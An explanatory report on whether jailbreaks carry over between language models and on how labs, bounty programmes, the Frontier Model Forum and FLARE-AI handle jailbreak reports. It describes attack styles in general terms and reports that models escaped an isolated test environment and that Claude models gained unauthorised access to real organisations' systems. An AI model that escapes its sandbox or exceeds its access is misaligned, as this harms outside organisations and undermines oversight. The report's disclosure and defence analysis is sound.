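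These models had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than Claude or ChatGPT, and came from one family. The automated grader also missed many refusals. It counted 53% of responses to the jailbreak prompts as non-refusals, but a correction based on human checks lowered this to 28%. The carry-over percentages are therefore rough, but the gap between runs also appeared in answers the researchers labelled by hand.

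In this experiment, about six in ten jailbreaks that worked reliably on one model also worked reliably on another that had learned from different text. If the pattern holds for larger models, a lab that is warned about a jailbreak has good reason to test it. However, all the models had the same safety training, so fewer jailbreaks could carry over between companies whose safety training differs.

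A lab should be careful about adopting a competitor's priorities, because if it fixes only the competitor's worst problem, it could easily miss its own. When two models came from separate training runs on the same text, the most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both only 27% of the time. In the maths tutor test, Sonnet 4 resisted false appeals to authority that often persuaded o3, while o3 resisted claims that the rules had changed, which often persuaded Sonnet 4.

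A lab that can't reproduce a reported jailbreak may still be vulnerable to a slightly different version. A warning is therefore more useful if it describes the general technique, so the recipient can test variants like those in Peng and colleagues' rapid repair method.

The safeguards around a model also affect which findings carry over from one lab to another. In FAR.AI's tests, none of the combinations that reliably broke Grok 4.5 reliably broke Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A warning about Grok might therefore be urgent for one company but already out of date for another, even if their underlying models have similar weaknesses.

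Transfer may also help defenders. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates whether jailbreaks written for large models also work on small ones, and whether a developer could use this for defence. If these jailbreaks do transfer, the developer could try a suspicious prompt on a small, cheap model first and block it if that model gives a harmful answer. This would miss any jailbreak that works only on the large model.

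## Why labs share some findings and withhold others

A lab can check its own model for a jailbreak that worked on a competitor's, but only if someone tells it about the jailbreak. AI companies publish a good deal about how their defences work and much less about where they fail. Competition is part of the reason, and the law and the danger of the material probably explain much of the rest.

### Whether labs gain by sharing

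The argument that labs gain by sharing safety work depends on how customers react to failures. If ChatGPT can't solve a customer's problem, Anthropic can win the customer by showing that Claude can. But if ChatGPT blackmailed a customer, Anthropic would struggle to prove that Claude was any safer, because such failures are rare in every model, and the customer might give up on AI altogether. On this view, one lab's serious safety failure hurts all of them, so each has a reason to share its safety methods while keeping secret the methods that make its models more capable.

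The same reasoning implies that labs will spend too little on safety. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and would save each of five labs $4 million. It is worth $20 million to the industry but only $4 million to any one lab, so no lab has a commercial reason to fund it alone.

This argument applies poorly to refusals. A model that won't answer a question is no more useful to a customer than one that can't, and anyone can compare two models by asking them the same harmless question. A lab whose model makes fewer false refusals has a visible advantage and a reason not to tell competitors how it reduced them.

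Defenders of the original argument reply that accurate refusals are only one part of safety research, and no longer the main part. Labs also study whether models deceive people or resist oversight, and customers can't easily compare models on these behaviors. The original argument may still hold for safety research in general, but its defenders concede the point about false refusals. Jailbreak resistance is an intermediate case, since most customers never try a jailbreak but may see one on social media.

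Labs have published substantial work on making refusals accurate, so they don't seem to treat it mainly as a trade secret. Anthropic has published the design of two generations of Constitutional Classifiers, OpenAI the reward it uses for safe completions, and Google DeepMind its experiments with probes. OpenAI also released gpt-oss-safeguard for anyone to download.

Labs are less open about results that would let outsiders compare them. Anthropic didn't publish the share of harmful requests that its revised biology classifier misses, and OpenAI has disclosed little about how well its production classifiers work. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look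 worse than competitors' models.

This record only weakly supports the idea that labs share out of common interest. A lab loses little by publishing a method if competitors still have to generate the data, train the classifier and set the threshold themselves. Publishing can also attract customers and researchers.

The clearest case of one lab's disclosure helping another involved a security incident rather than a jailbreak. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the news led the company to review its own tests, where it found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic published them nine days after OpenAI's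 disclosure and encouraged other labs to carry out similar reviews. Both companies admitted something embarrassing, although OpenAI may not have been able to keep its incident secret because it had affected another company.

### Barriers other than competition

There is good evidence that details of a defence can help attackers. Derya and Sunar got past JBShield by studying how it worked, and AISI's testers had inside access to OpenAI's safeguards when they broke GPT-5.6. No one has published a comparison showing how much longer AISI would have needed without that access. This risk is a stronger reason to keep details from the public than from another lab's safety team.

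Attack data is also dangerous in itself. Anyone who steals a collection of working jailbreaks can use it, and the training data for a weapons classifier includes harmful answers written by a model without safety training. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* describes plans by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to share some safety tools privately because they are "too sensitive to release publicly".

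Customers' conversations are probably the best evidence of false refusals, but they are private. A hospital that lets Anthropic keep its staff's questions for 30 days hasn't agreed to let OpenAI read them. This presumably limits what labs share, though there is little public evidence of how much. Labs could avoid some of the problem by sharing invented requests that resemble the real ones.

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, restricts agreements between rivals. For example, if several labs agreed on which requests to refuse, a regulator might ask whether they had agreed to limit what they sell. The Frontier Model Forum spent a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to define what they could share, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. This suggests that companies take the legal risk seriously, but it doesn't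 show that the law has stopped any particular exchange.

The role of liability is more speculative. A company that records a flaw and doesn't fix it may create evidence of negligence for a later lawsuit. Writing in AI Frontiers in August 2026, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, suggest that this gives labs a reason to leave jailbreak reports unanswered. They point out that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill to limit AI companies' liability for mass harm, then retreated after a public backlash. The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that any lab ignored a report because of it. Understaffing would also explain unanswered reports.

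Fear of regulators can have a similar effect. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reports, which a law or agreement usually requires. It warns that companies will share less if joining a voluntary exchange triggers a duty to file such reports. The Forum represents the companies that would have to file the reports, so it has an interest in keeping the two separate, but the incentive is real.

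### How outsiders report a jailbreak

Many companies that use AI have no way for outsiders to report a flaw in it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) identifies 96 vendors with neither a disclosure policy nor an email address for security reports. Seven others explicitly reject reports about AI. The travel site Tripadvisor, for example, classes attacks on its AI systems as ineligible.

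All the leading developers have some way to receive complaints, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a clear channel for reporting jailbreaks. Many of these reporting channels require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the researcher from discussing the findings.

| Route, as of August 2026 | Who can use it | Payment | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
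| **OpenAI and Anthropic bounties** for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks | People the company accepts | Yes | NDA with no end date |
| **Anthropic's cyber programme** for Fable 5 | Anyone | No | No NDA; publication once the timing is coordinated |
| **Google's feedback tools** | Any user | No | No means of describing the method |
| **SpaceXAI's safety email address** | Anyone | No | No stated process for coordinating publication |

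Confidentiality is meant to keep attackers from learning of a jailbreak before the developer can fix it. But Anthropic's bounty terms also require confidentiality about jailbreaks it has already resolved, and OpenAI's state that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." A researcher who discovers that one technique works on both companies' models may not be free to warn the second company. In ordinary software security, researchers have traditionally agreed to stay silent for a few months and could still warn other affected companies privately.

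Researchers who won't sign, or whom a company doesn't accept, have few safe options. Trying to get harmful answers from a model breaks the companies' usage policies, and the legal protection they offer security researchers may not extend to jailbreaks. Some researchers post their findings on social media instead. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

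The company that receives a report also decides how serious the problem is, often by criteria the researcher can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this encourages companies to understate severity, because companies advertise how well their models withstand testing. When a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic examined the examples and rejected the claim. According to SecurityWeek's Kovacs, the company said some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic may well have been right, but it was judging its own product, so its conclusion would have been more convincing from someone else.

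Anthropic's cyber programme removes several of these obstacles by letting anyone submit a finding without an NDA and report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between this programme and Anthropic's weapons bounty to outside pressure after the US government's action against Fable 5. The timing fits their explanation, but the difference in subject matter may also play a part. Security professionals already have customs for disclosing flaws, and a leaked biological weapons jailbreak could do harm that a later fix would not undo.

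Google gives a different reason for excluding jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme. It argues that a disclosure programme isn't the right solution because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google directs people to the feedback tools in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples, as Peng and colleagues found with rapid repair.

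They also tried Google's tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and has nowhere to explain the technique that produced it. Google warns on a separate form for legal complaints that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action.

Even a company that needs years to build a better defence can use reported examples of what gets past its current one to train and test classifiers. Google is right that no single repair will end jailbreaks, and Peng and colleagues tested only six known techniques, but neither fact is a good reason to turn away reports.

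SpaceXAI also excludes jailbreaks from its bounty programme but provides an email address for safety problems. Barton-Cooper emailed that address in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. The email included screenshots showing partly redacted instructions for a chemical weapon. This is one person's account of one report. Gleave describes better treatment at labs where FAR.AI has personal contacts, but most researchers lack such contacts.

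### The December 2026 complaint about Anthropic

*Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek news site iGuRu.gr, relays a researcher's complaint that Anthropic ignored reports despite having formal channels for them. He says he told the company about two jailbreaks that worked on Claude, and that it marked them as resolved. A few days before Anthropic's stock market flotation, he retried one, a method called Inception, and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. He says the company didn't answer his messages.

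The researcher is almost certainly David Kuszmar. The complaint links to the magazine IEEE Spectrum, where *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026) had described jailbreaks that worked on nearly all major models. He is also credited with Inception in a public record from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the repair of software flaws.

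CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists Claude among eight affected services. CERT/CC notified Anthropic on March 6, 2025, and had received no statement from the company when it published the record seven weeks later. Of the seven companies in the record's vendor list, only DeepSeek had replied. It said the finding was a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture.

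The record doesn't show what happened in late 2026, including whether Anthropic had ever fixed Inception, whether the prompts worked again or whether the company ignored later emails. A company that issued no statement may still have acted, since CERT/CC noted that various vendors had changed their services to block the jailbreaks.

If Kuszmar's account is accurate, Anthropic either closed the report without a lasting fix or let an old weakness return, which a routine test with old jailbreaks should have caught. The harm would depend on what the prompts can now get the model to produce. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but thought the risk was greater because they worked on so many services.

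### The exchanges that already exist

The main private channel between labs is the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, which all its member companies signed in March 2025. In June 2026, the Forum's executive director told a US congressional subcommittee that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

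According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models and safeguards, including jailbreaks
- threats, such as the people or groups trying to attack or manipulate a model
- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons or hacking

Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security. For example, they can train a model on it to close a known safety gap, or use it to design tests and improve safeguards. These limits make it easier for a company to disclose a weakness without helping a competitor build a better product. The limits may be hard to apply to refusals, because reducing false refusals also makes a product more attractive.

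The Forum said in February 2026 that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use requests in cybersecurity and biology, which could help reduce both false refusals and missed harm. By May it was reporting "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither update gives the number of jailbreaks shared, the time members took to act on them or the effect on any model, so outsiders can't tell whether the agreement prevents much harm.

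Labs can also work together directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models in 2025. Two government testers, AISI and CAISI, have each examined several developers' systems, so they are better placed than any one company to notice when the same technique works on more than one. CNAS wants the US government to turn its improvised response to Fable 5 into a permanent process for assessing such findings.

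The most ambitious new channel for outsiders is FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system that researchers released on July 1, 2026. Jaycox, Slattery and Butters (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found that researchers often don't know where to send a report, and that the organisations that receive one rarely pass it on.

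*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. FLARE-AI replaces these with a single form of up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only the questions relevant to the case. It then suggests which developers, coordinators and databases should receive the report.

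One of those recipients is CERT/CC, whose staff review reports from FLARE-AI and contact the affected companies if they seem serious enough, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also add the flaw to the public catalogue that security teams use to track software vulnerabilities. This addresses a weakness in reporting, since someone who finds a flaw in one product seldom checks every other product built on the same model.

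FLARE-AI was still a demonstration at its launch and could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Its success also depends on companies responding to the reports. CERT/CC's experience with Inception isn't encouraging, though it came more than a year before FLARE-AI.

### The clearing-house proposal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house that would receive jailbreak reports and pass them to every affected lab. An earlier group of researchers planned a similar Disclosure Coordination Center and was discussing it with possible partners, according to Myers in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*. US federal initiatives have also included calls for a clearing house for AI and cybersecurity.

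Under the 2026 proposal, a report would go through the following steps:

1. A researcher submits a jailbreak at any time of year, after the clearing house has checked the researcher's identity and agreed limited confidentiality terms.
2. The clearing house rates its severity by a common standard that all the leading labs have helped to write. Outside specialists check whether the model's answers are really dangerous.
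3. It notifies all affected labs and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and sets a period of secrecy long enough for a reasonable repair.
4. It helps the labs share repairs, for example by securely hosting data they can use to train classifiers.
5. When the period ends, it pays the researcher from a fund that the labs provide and helps the researcher publish the findings with credit.
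6. It publishes figures for each model, including the number and severity of jailbreaks and the time taken to fix them.

Labs could adopt some of this without waiting for a new organisation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask labs to publish their severity criteria, keep bounty programmes open all year and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. Under their proposal, NDAs could still cover harmful answers and complete prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after the lab fixed the flaw, and could warn governments and other labs.

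The main benefit would be speed. If jailbreaks carried over between commercial systems as often as they did between Chang and colleagues' small models, a warning sent to five other labs would reach about three that were vulnerable, and the other two would run an unnecessary test. The proportion could be much lower for labs with strong classifiers.

Sorting the reports would take a lot of work. Gray Swan's November 2026 contest alone produced nearly 160,000 successful messages, most of them probably variations on far fewer techniques. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports state how often relevant prompts produce the unwanted answer, which would help staff tell a dependable jailbreak from a lucky result. Staff would still need experts in biology, chemistry and hacking to judge the answers, and few people have that knowledge.

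The clearing house would also hold working attacks on every major model, which would make it a target for spies and criminals. If each lab kept its jailbreaks secret, a break-in at one lab would expose only that lab. The clearing house could reduce the danger by deleting complete prompts once the flaws were fixed, but labs might need them for later tests.

Funding is another difficulty, because labs that pay for the bounties would be financing an organisation that publishes unflattering figures about them, and any of them could threaten to leave. Government money would reduce that pressure but might make foreign companies less willing to take part. A lab outside the system could still be vulnerable when the secrecy period ends and the researcher publishes.

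A time limit also suits software flaws better than jailbreaks. A software company can usually remove a flaw completely, but a repaired classifier may still miss variants of the same technique. Developers can't recall downloadable model weights for repair, so for those models the clearing house would have to decide whether publishing a technique would ever be safe.

Publishing the proposed figures could increase false refusals. A company could shorten its published repair time by blocking everything that resembles a reported jailbreak, including harmless requests like the coding ones that Anthropic's June 2026 repair caught. Its record would improve, but programmers or biologists would lose useful answers. To discourage this, the clearing house would need to test each repaired system on harmless requests and publish the change in its false refusal rate beside the repair time.
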